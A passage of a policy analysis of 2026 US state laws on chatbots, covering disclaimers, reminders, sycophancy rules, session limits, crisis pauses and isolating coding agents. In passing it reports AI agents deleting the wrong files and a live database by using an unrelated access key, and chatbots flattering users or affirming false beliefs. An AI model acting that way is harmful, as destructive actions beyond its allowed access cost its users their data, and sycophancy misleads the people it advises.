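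A later study found more disclaimers, but it doesn't show that they have become more common again. *Curbside Chatbots* (Flathers, Noorily and colleagues, 2026) collected 35,055 answers to mental-health questions from 41 models and found a disclaimer in 11% of the answers. Just over half the models included one in fewer than 2% of their answers, while Qwen 3.5 Plus did so in 91%. The results also depend heavily on which questions are asked. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave a disclaimer in 80.7% of its mental-health answers in the earlier study, but in no more than 24% in this one, whether the question came from a clinician, a caregiver or a patient.

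Models' answers include advice to see a professional far more often than they include a disclosure of the model's limits. Flathers and colleagues found such advice in 85% of answers. *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels* (Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues, 2026) found it in 97% of 908 answers to patients' questions. Grok 3's answers to Sharma and colleagues' medical questions contained no disclaimers, but 89% of its answers to Reis and colleagues included advice to see a professional, sometimes urgently. Patients may benefit more from that advice than from "I'm not a doctor", because it tells them what to do. Even so, the decline in disclaimers weakens the argument that companies can be trusted to keep a notice once they have introduced it.

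### What companies asked for in Hawaii

A large developer, a small firm and a trade group all commented on Hawaii's chatbot bill, SB 3001, and their comments show which parts of such a law companies object to. The bill combined AI disclosures and hourly reminders with crisis protocols, protections for minors and annual reports. Tolentino (2026), in *Testimony of the Department of Commerce and Consumer Affairs*, supported its aims on behalf of the state's consumer-protection office and called AI sycophancy "a real risk". The office also asked for money to hire a technologist to help enforce the law.

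Google supported the bill in testimony filed with Tolentino's and said that legislation could set a "responsibility floor" for the whole industry. It also proposed several amendments:

- reminders every three hours instead of every hour
- no right for users to sue
- duties only toward users who are signed in
- an exemption for AI built into other products, such as Google Maps and Google Docs
- a year to prepare

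Aidgentic, a small company that builds on other firms' models, opposed the bill. It objected mainly to being liable for harmful replies that it had no technical means of preventing, and did not specifically complain about the wording or frequency of the notices.

NetChoice, the trade group that has sued over social media labels, opposed Hawaii's SB 3001 but accepted its AI disclosure. Bos (2026), in *Hawaii SB 3001 Testimony in Opposition*, called disclosure and crisis protocols "thoughtful policy concepts". She asked legislators to remove the advertising restrictions, design limits and reporting duties, and warned that penalties of $1,000 per violation, up to $1 million per operator, would hurt small companies most.

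Green (2026) told legislators in *Gov. Msg. No. 1350* that he had signed the bill on 14 July. According to Gluck and Fryc's tracker, the law requires hourly reminders for minors, so Google did not get the longer interval it wanted.

### Google and the bills in other states

Hawaii's bill was one of six that closely resembled an Oregon law but added terms more favourable to companies, according to Transformer's *Six states, one playbook*. Five of the six exempted chatbots built into another service. The bills also limited lawsuits against companies and narrowly defined when the extra duties toward children applied. In Hawaii's bill, those duties applied only if the company knew or was reasonably certain that a user was a minor, while Arizona's covered only minors with an account. Google had voiced support for the bills in Hawaii, Nebraska and Arizona.

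The similar wording suggests some coordination but doesn't prove that Google wrote the bills. Google did not respond to Transformer's questions about its role. Koustubh Bagchi of the Chamber of Progress, a trade group whose members include Google and OpenAI, said he had not seen a model bill, though he described Google as "consistent on what they want to see". In February, Google openly asked Hawaii to exempt AI built into other products, and by mid-March the state's bill had a similar exemption. Google's request may have led to the change, but others may have asked for it too.

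Under the exemption, a chatbot inside a social network or search page might not have to remind users that it is an AI, even if people used it in the same way as a stand-alone chatbot that had to.

### What child-safety groups and psychologists want

Child-safety groups generally consider notices inadequate. Sam Hiner of the Young People's Alliance told Transformer that the bills risked "cementing the status quo" while legislators believed they had fixed the problem. Fairplay wrote its model bill with the Electronic Privacy Information Center and the Consumer Federation of America, and more than 70 organisations have endorsed it. The federation's *The People-First Chatbot Bill* compares chatbots to chargers that start fires and airbags that fail. A better label would not fix a charger that catches fire, so the comparison mainly supports making companies liable for defective designs.

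Common Sense Media's *Google’s Gemini Platforms for Kids and Teens Pose Risks Despite Added Filters* (2025) also focuses on design. The group rated Gemini's under-13 and teen versions as high risk because they seemed to be adult products with safety features added, a problem that a warning banner would not have fixed.

JCOTS cites an American Psychological Association survey in which 39% of psychologists had patients who used AI to diagnose themselves, and 35% had patients who treated a chatbot as an extra mental-health professional. The figures don't show that this use harmed patients or that psychologists want a label. The association has called AI literacy an "imperative" skill for teenagers, a position that favours teaching over warnings. In psychiatry, Allen Frances and his co-author have called for medicine-style testing, which would demand much more of companies than a label.

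### ITIF's case against relying on labels

ITIF expects chatbot labels to become like cookie banners, which most people click through without reading. It calls the labels "a meaningless box for platforms to check" and says they would waste users' time and companies' money. It also thinks chatbot companies should be free to decide whether and when to suggest a break, as streaming services do when they ask if anyone is still watching.

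ITIF's donors have included Google, Microsoft and other large technology companies, which gives readers a reason to check its claims but doesn't make them wrong. Evidence on habituation supports ITIF's prediction that people will stop reading a repeated notice. But the cookie comparison fits a pop-up better than a permanent banner, because a banner requires no click.

ITIF supports some notices. It wants legislators to require a label on paid content in chatbot replies, and it encourages companies to agree on standards for "emotional dependency disclosures". The first is reasonable, since a label on a sponsored recommendation shows the user which sentence to discount. The second is harder to reconcile with ITIF's main argument, because if people ignore a legally required warning about dependence, they will probably also ignore one that companies have agreed on.

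ITIF could reply that companies can revise a voluntary notice more quickly when it fails. But they can also remove it, as companies have done with medical disclaimers. JCOTS concludes from the history of social media that companies' voluntary commitments have been largely ineffective, though this conclusion covers many kinds of commitments, not just notices.

### Will companies resist or welcome a mandate?

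Companies might fight a label because it would reduce use, or they might welcome it as a cheap alternative to design rules. The record supports each prediction for a different kind of notice.

NetChoice's testimony in Hawaii fits the second prediction well, since the group accepted the disclosure and asked legislators to drop the limits on design. But its lawsuits over social media labels suggest that it would fight a chatbot notice about harm. Some of those labels also interrupt users, so the lawsuits can't show how companies would respond to a banner that named a hazard without interrupting anyone.

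New York's accuracy notice is a partial exception. OpenAI's trade groups lobbied against the bill even though ChatGPT already displays a similar sentence, so they may have objected more to the legal duty than to the wording.

In its testimony, Google also supported rules against romantic or sentient personas for minors, and against rewards that encourage them to keep chatting. Google already had protections against such personas, so the persona rule would have required little change from it, while a companion app built around romance would have had to change its product. Large companies may therefore accept both notices and design rules if they already comply and their competitors don't. They are likely to resist a notice that interrupts people often, names a hazard or lets users sue.

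### What users would put up with

Americans broadly support regulating AI, but they may not support labels such as an hourly pop-up. JCOTS cites an Ipsos survey in which 60% favoured government regulation to ensure that AI outputs do not cause harm. Frequent users would be most affected by the labels. A 2026 Pew survey found that about a quarter of American adults used chatbots almost daily, while 14% had used them for companionship or emotional support. A reminder shown to everyone would therefore interrupt many people who use a chatbot only for work or information.

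Users accept some caution. In *But it sounded confident*, a study of medical advice, participants wanted chatbots to acknowledge their limits more explicitly and to recommend medical care more strongly in serious cases. But disclaimers were only modestly and inconsistently associated with people's willingness to seek a second opinion, so people may welcome a warning without acting on it.

How much a notice annoys users probably depends on how often it appears and how relevant it is. The best evidence comes from coding agents, where many developers have turned off permission prompts. Those prompts can appear hundreds of times a week, so they are weak evidence of how users would react to one banner or a reminder every three hours. They are more relevant to a warning attached to every reply.

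Chatbots already vary their disclaimers according to who seems to be asking. Flathers and colleagues found disclaimers in 6% of answers to questions written as if by a clinician, compared with 14% for questions written as if by patients and caregivers. A psychiatrist would probably find a fixed legal notice more tiresome than a patient would. But a chatbot that omitted the notice for anyone who sounded like an expert could also omit it for a patient who had learned the clinical vocabulary.

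### The disadvantage of warning first

A company that is the only one to add a warning risks losing customers to its competitors. Suppose two companion apps have a million users each, and one adds a warning about dependence. If 3% of its users move to the other app, it will have 970,000 users and its competitor 1,030,000, even if the apps are equally risky.

If the law requires both apps to warn, users can't avoid the notice by switching between them. Some may still give up companion apps altogether. If 1% do, both companies shrink to 990,000 users and neither gains an advantage over the other. The legislature may have wanted part of that loss, if the people who leave had become dependent on the apps.

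These numbers are invented, and the real disadvantage may be small. People who saw the explicit warnings in the banner experiment were less inclined to return, but the researchers did not offer them an unlabelled chatbot to switch to. ChatGPT displays an accuracy notice on the chat screen and Grok does not, but there is no evidence that ChatGPT loses users to Grok because of this.

A duty also helps only if it covers the products people would switch to. A stand-alone companion app could still lose users to an exempt chatbot inside a social network, or to a model that people run at home. Google asked Hawaii for a minimum standard for the whole industry and an exemption for AI built into other products, but a broad exemption would bring back the disadvantage that the standard was meant to remove.

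## Warning users compared with changing the product

A warning is often the cheapest response to a hazard, but safety engineers treat it as the last resort. Under their usual rule, often called the hierarchy of controls, designers first try to remove the hazard. If they can't, they put a guard between it and the user. They then warn users about any danger that remains.

A lawnmower's maker, for example, can't remove the blade, because the blade cuts the grass. As a guard, US rules have since 1982 required a control on the handle that stops the blade within three seconds of the user letting go. A sticker also warns people to keep their hands clear, but it works only if they remember it when their hands are near the blade. The control works even for someone who is careless or can't read.

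A chatbot can also contradict its own warnings. *AB 1988* (2026), by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, quotes a report by Minnesota's attorney general, Keith Ellison, who wrote that chatbots' design conveys a misleading "humanness" despite reminders inside the product. He added, without giving figures, that even trained engineers had confused chatbots with people.

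### Whether the rule fits chatbots

The rule is easiest to apply to hazards nobody wants, such as an agent erasing the wrong database. Many people, however, want a chatbot to be warm. The same committee analysis quotes researchers who found that users value companions for comfort, constant availability and freedom from judgement, and often use them alongside human relationships. Warmth is therefore more like the mower's blade, which makes the product useful, than like a missing guard.

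The benefit may be smaller than it feels. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, four weeks with a relationship-seeking chatbot did not detectably improve people's emotional or social health. But adults are entitled to enjoy things that don't improve their health, so this result doesn't justify making chatbots less warm.

Sycophancy looks easier to remove, since few people would knowingly ask for bad advice, but it may be partly tied to warmth. In 2025, Lujain Ibrahim, Franziska Hafner and Luc Rocher trained five language models to sound warmer and found that their error rates rose by 10 to 30 percentage points. The warmer models were also more likely to affirm false beliefs, especially when the user expressed sadness. The experiment doesn't prove that users must choose between warmth and accuracy, because a developer who trained for both might do better.

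| Hazard | Notice | Change to the product | Evidence for the change | What users may lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with someone who is wrong | Sycophancy warning | Less sycophantic training | Fairly good | Some warmth |
| Emotional dependence | Dependence warning | Less simulated affection | One month-long trial | Company they enjoy |
| Emotional dependence | Break reminder | Session limits | None for chatbots; weak for games | Help with useful work |
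| Suicidal crisis | Crisis referral | Pause until a person reviews the chat | None for chatbots | A confidant at a bad moment |
| Destructive commands | Permission prompt | Isolation, backups and undo | Good | Some speed and storage |

### Less sycophantic training

Developers can make a model less sycophantic. OpenAI reported in 2025 that GPT-5 gave sycophantic replies less than 6% of the time on prompts designed to provoke them, down from 14.5% for an earlier model. OpenAI ran the test itself, and the test measured replies rather than effects on users.

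The best evidence about users comes from comparing two experiments described earlier. In Cheng and colleagues' live chats, replacing the sycophantic model with a less sycophantic one lowered people's sense of being right by about one point on a seven-point scale. The sycophancy banner, which mainly changed people's opinion of the chatbot, lowered it by roughly an eighth of a point, if at all. The comparison is rough, because the less sycophantic model was openly critical. Still, changing the model would do better than the banner even if its effect were much smaller than in that experiment.

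The drawback of changing the product is that some users prefer the old behaviour. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, many complained that the new model was colder, and the company restored the old one to paying customers within days. A company may lose customers if it is the only one to reduce sycophancy or to add warnings, so a legal duty on all companies could help in both cases.

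Such a duty is hard to word. A June draft of California's new chatbot law defined "sycophantic" as validating a user's preferences mainly to increase engagement, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026). The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), instead refers to "excessive praise or flattery that is disproportionate to the context". An inspector can recognise praise without studying a company's motives. But the final wording may not cover a chatbot that calmly assures a boy he was right to drop a friend, because the chatbot agrees with him without praising him.

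### Limits on simulated affection

New York has gone furthest in restricting companion features for minors. Governor Kathy Hochul signed S9051B on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), the text that legislators passed, lists twelve "unsafe AI companion features". Operators may not offer them to anyone under 18. They include:

- suggesting that the chatbot is human, alive or experiences human emotions
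- implying a personal relationship with the user
- flattery or sycophancy
- asking about the user's feelings unprompted
- using personal or health information that the user gave more than twelve hours earlier

The law covers almost any chatbot that holds an adaptive conversation, and the attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation. The strongest evidence for the law is Kirk and colleagues' trial of relationship-seeking chatbots, but the participants were adults, and the researchers tested a general style of behaviour, not twelve separate features.

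Some of the restrictions would deprive children of useful help. A homework chatbot might have to discard overnight any record that a pupil is dyslexic. The law also bans output framed as the chatbot's personal opinion, which could cover "I think your second essay is better". A ban on suggesting that the chatbot is a fictional human character could stop a drama student from rehearsing a scene with a chatbot playing Juliet. Justine Gluck, who co-wrote the legislation tracker cited earlier, doubts that operators can tell "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins", according to ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026). The Business Council of New York State went further in a memo quoted in Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*, arguing that the bill would in effect ban minors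 from increasingly essential tools.

### Capability, output or effort

Whether a design rule becomes a ban depends partly on what an operator must prove. According to IBTimes UK's *Connecticut Lawmakers Pass Landmark Bill Banning AI Sex Chatbots for Minors*, the state bars companies from offering anyone under 18 a chatbot capable of erotic or sexually explicit interaction. A large language model can produce almost any kind of text, and no developer can show that it will never produce a particular kind. DLA Piper (2026) therefore concludes that the law, which appears to cover every general-purpose consumer chatbot, may work as a ban on chatbots for minors.

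New York's rule concerns a chatbot's output. Suppose 100,000 children each receive 50 replies a day, and one reply in 10,000 is flattering. The maximum penalty for those 500 flattering replies would be $12.5 million a day. The law prohibits a "design feature" that produces such replies, so an operator could argue that rare lapses don't count. But it might still decide that refusing to serve minors is safer than testing that argument in court.

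California's SB 1119 requires operators to take "reasonable measures" to prevent listed chatbot behaviour, such as claiming to be conscious, expressing romantic interest or encouraging a child to rely on the chatbot for emotional support. An operator that tests and corrects its model has a defence if a bad reply gets through. This standard is the most practical of the three because it doesn't require an unpredictable product to be perfect. But it leaves more for a court to decide, and a company might present weak measures as reasonable.

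### Session limits

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119 on 10 September 2026, along with twelve other bills on children's online safety (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). The law is named after Adam Raine, whose parents sued OpenAI after his suicide. From July 2027, it requires companion chatbots to limit children by default to one hour per session and two hours a day. Only a parent can change those limits, and only through an account linked to the child's.

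Unlike a break reminder, a time limit doesn't depend on a child deciding to stop, but it may not reduce total use by much. In 2019, China limited minors to 90 minutes of online gaming on most days. A 2023 study by David Zendle and colleagues examined billions of hours of play and found no credible evidence that heavy gaming had declined. Their data didn't separate children from adults, so they could have missed a fall among children. Even so, the study is a reason not to assume that a legal limit will work.

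California's daily limit applies separately to each operator, so a girl using companion apps from three operators could still chat for six hours a day. The law also doesn't define how long she must stop before a new session begins. A limit based on time treats all uses alike, so it could cut her off while she is revising for an exam, even if she is in no danger of depending on the chatbot.

### Crisis pauses

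California's AB 1988 would have interrupted a chat after a second credible expression of crisis within 72 hours, for adults as well as children. The California Board of Behavioral Sciences' *AB 1988* (2026) shows that an early version set the pause at twenty minutes. Legislators then changed the bill so that the pause would last until a human moderator had read the exchange and decided what to do.

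Some evidence supports putting a barrier in front of a person in crisis. Britain restricted the size of paracetamol packs in 1998, and Keith Hawton and colleagues later estimated that deaths from paracetamol poisoning in England and Wales fell by 43% over the next eleven years. But pausing a chatbot interrupts a conversation rather than restricting a means of suicide. The pause could save a user's life if the chatbot was encouraging the danger, but it could also leave him alone at the worst time if the chatbot was his only comfort. In a survey of 1,006 students who used Replika, published by Bethanie Maples and colleagues in 2024, about 3% reported that it had halted their suicidal thoughts. These self-reports can't establish that the chatbot prevented any deaths, but they are a reason to keep the pause short.

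The length of the pause would depend on staffing. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that 0.15% of weekly users showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. At that rate, an operator with 10 million weekly users in California would have 15,000 such users a week. If a third of them triggered a pause and each review took fifteen minutes, the operator would need seven or eight moderators on duty around the clock. A large company could easily afford this. A small one might leave someone who wrote at 3 a.m. waiting several hours for a review.

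AB 1988 passed the Assembly in May 2026, but GovBuddy's *AB 1988* (2026) records that its author had three Senate committee hearings cancelled in June. The two-year session ended on 31 August, so the bill almost certainly died in the Senate. SB 1119 sets a milder requirement for protecting children. If an operator finds a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm, it must notify a linked parent or give the child a direct connection to a helpline. News reports describing the law as requiring parental alerts omit the helpline option.

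### Isolated environments, backups and undo

The engineers' rule applies best to commands written by an AI. An operator can run an agent in an isolated environment, where it can reach only one project and the websites it needs. There, the agent that mistook "~" for an unwanted file would have erased only a disposable folder. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database used an unrelated access key, which isolation could have kept out of its reach. After Jason Lemkin's loss, Replit began automatically separating development databases from live ones.

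Isolation can also reduce the number of notices. Anthropic reported in 2025 that isolation cut permission prompts by 84% in the company's own use, because the agent no longer had to ask before acting inside its boundary. Most of the removed prompts were presumably false alarms about harmless actions.

The drawbacks are modest. Developers have to set up the boundary, and some tasks fail until they widen it. Backups take up storage and must be somewhere the agent can't delete them. A delay before permanent deletion retains data that a customer may have good reason to want erased. Some actions, such as sending a password to a stranger, can't be undone, so a prompt is still useful when an agent needs to leave its isolated environment.

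### Whether labels displace stronger measures

If changing the product usually works better, a label could do harm by taking its place. The argument has four premises:

1. A label costs companies little.
2. Enacting one satisfies people who wanted the government to act.
3. Those people then stop pressing for stronger measures.
4. Without the label, the stronger measures would have come sooner.

The first premise is mostly true of a banner, and psychological research gives some support to the second and third. In six experiments published in 2019, David Hagmann, Emily Ho and George Loewenstein found that people were less willing to support a carbon tax when they were also offered a mild nudge toward green energy, even though they could support both. The effect disappeared when the researchers played down the tax's cost and explained how little the nudge would achieve. A label could create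 the same false hope of an easy fix, but legislators who know how weak labels are may be less likely to settle for one.

California in 2025 looks at first like a clear case of a weaker law displacing a stricter bill. Lawmakers weakened SB 243, the law with the three-hour reminder. CalMatters (2025) reported that a technology trade group came to support it, while child-safety groups switched to a stricter bill, AB 1064. James Steyer of Common Sense Media called SB 243 "basically a Nothing Burger", according to The Answer Detroit's *California governor signs law to protect kids*. Newsday reported that Newsom signed SB 243 and vetoed AB 1064 hours later.

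Newsom said he vetoed AB 1064 because it might amount to a total ban on chatbots for minors, and he promised to build on SB 243 the following year. He signed SB 1119 eleven months later. In New York, Hochul signed a reminder law in 2025 (Pluribus News, *N.Y. enacts companion chatbot guardrails*), about a year and a half before S9051B. The labels did not satisfy legislators for long in either state, but they may have delayed stricter laws somewhat, because a governor with a notice law to sign can veto a stricter bill without appearing to do nothing.

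California also moved quickly on social media. Newsom signed the state's mental-health label requirement in October 2025. The September 2026 package included a stronger law, which bars platforms from offering "addictive" features, such as endless scrolling, to users under 16. That law passed before any users had seen the label.

The history of tobacco is the best evidence that warnings displace stronger rules. In 1964 the Federal Trade Commission issued a rule requiring stark warnings on cigarette packs and in adverts. Congress overrode it the next year with a law that required a milder warning on packs only, and barred the commission from requiring one in adverts until 1969. The FDA gained power over cigarettes only in 2009. Australia, however, required picture warnings in 2006 and still banned branding on packs six years later. The American label did the most damage through the clauses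 attached to it, which blocked stronger rules whether or not the label satisfied the public. A chatbot labelling law that overrode state design rules would carry the same danger, while one that left them in place would probably cause much less delay.

Companies also don't always favour labels over design rules. OpenAI supported SB 1119, including its limits. But *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (McQue, 2026) describes technology companies trying to write state rules that exempt some of their key products. Such exemptions can weaken a design rule as easily as they can weaken a notice requirement.

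### Adult choice, speed and combining the two

Supporters of notices can fairly reply that an adult who knows the risks may still want an affectionate companion, and a notice leaves her free to have one. The companion restrictions in New York and California are meant for minors, but they also affect adults. Under New York's S9051B, an adult must pass an age check before an operator may offer her the restricted features. Under California's SB 1119, an operator that prefers not to check ages can apply the children's protections, including the time limits, to each user until it knows that the user is an adult.

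A default setting could preserve much of the same freedom. An operator could start every adult with a less sycophantic model and let them switch to a warmer one. People who never read a notice would still benefit, and those who valued warmth would need only a few seconds to change the setting. A notice could appear when they do, because it concerns that choice.

Notices can also take effect sooner. New York's reminder has been in force since November 2025, while its design rules start fourteen months later. The earlier date is useful only if the reminder helps, and no trial has established that it does. Design rules may also face longer lawsuits. A ban on flattery or opinions restricts what the chatbot may write, so a court that treated its replies as protected speech could apply strict scrutiny.

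Lawmakers can require both warnings and product changes. S9051B leaves New York's existing reminders in place, and Hunton's *Connecticut Signs Comprehensive AI Bill Into Law* describes AI disclosures alongside the safety duties in that state's act. California's new law also requires periodic notices to children that they are talking to an AI. But it repeals the three-hour reminder for minors, apparently from 1 January 2027, when California laws normally take effect, and the duties that replace it don't start until 1 July. Unless another law applies, California operators will have no specific duty to remind children during those six months.
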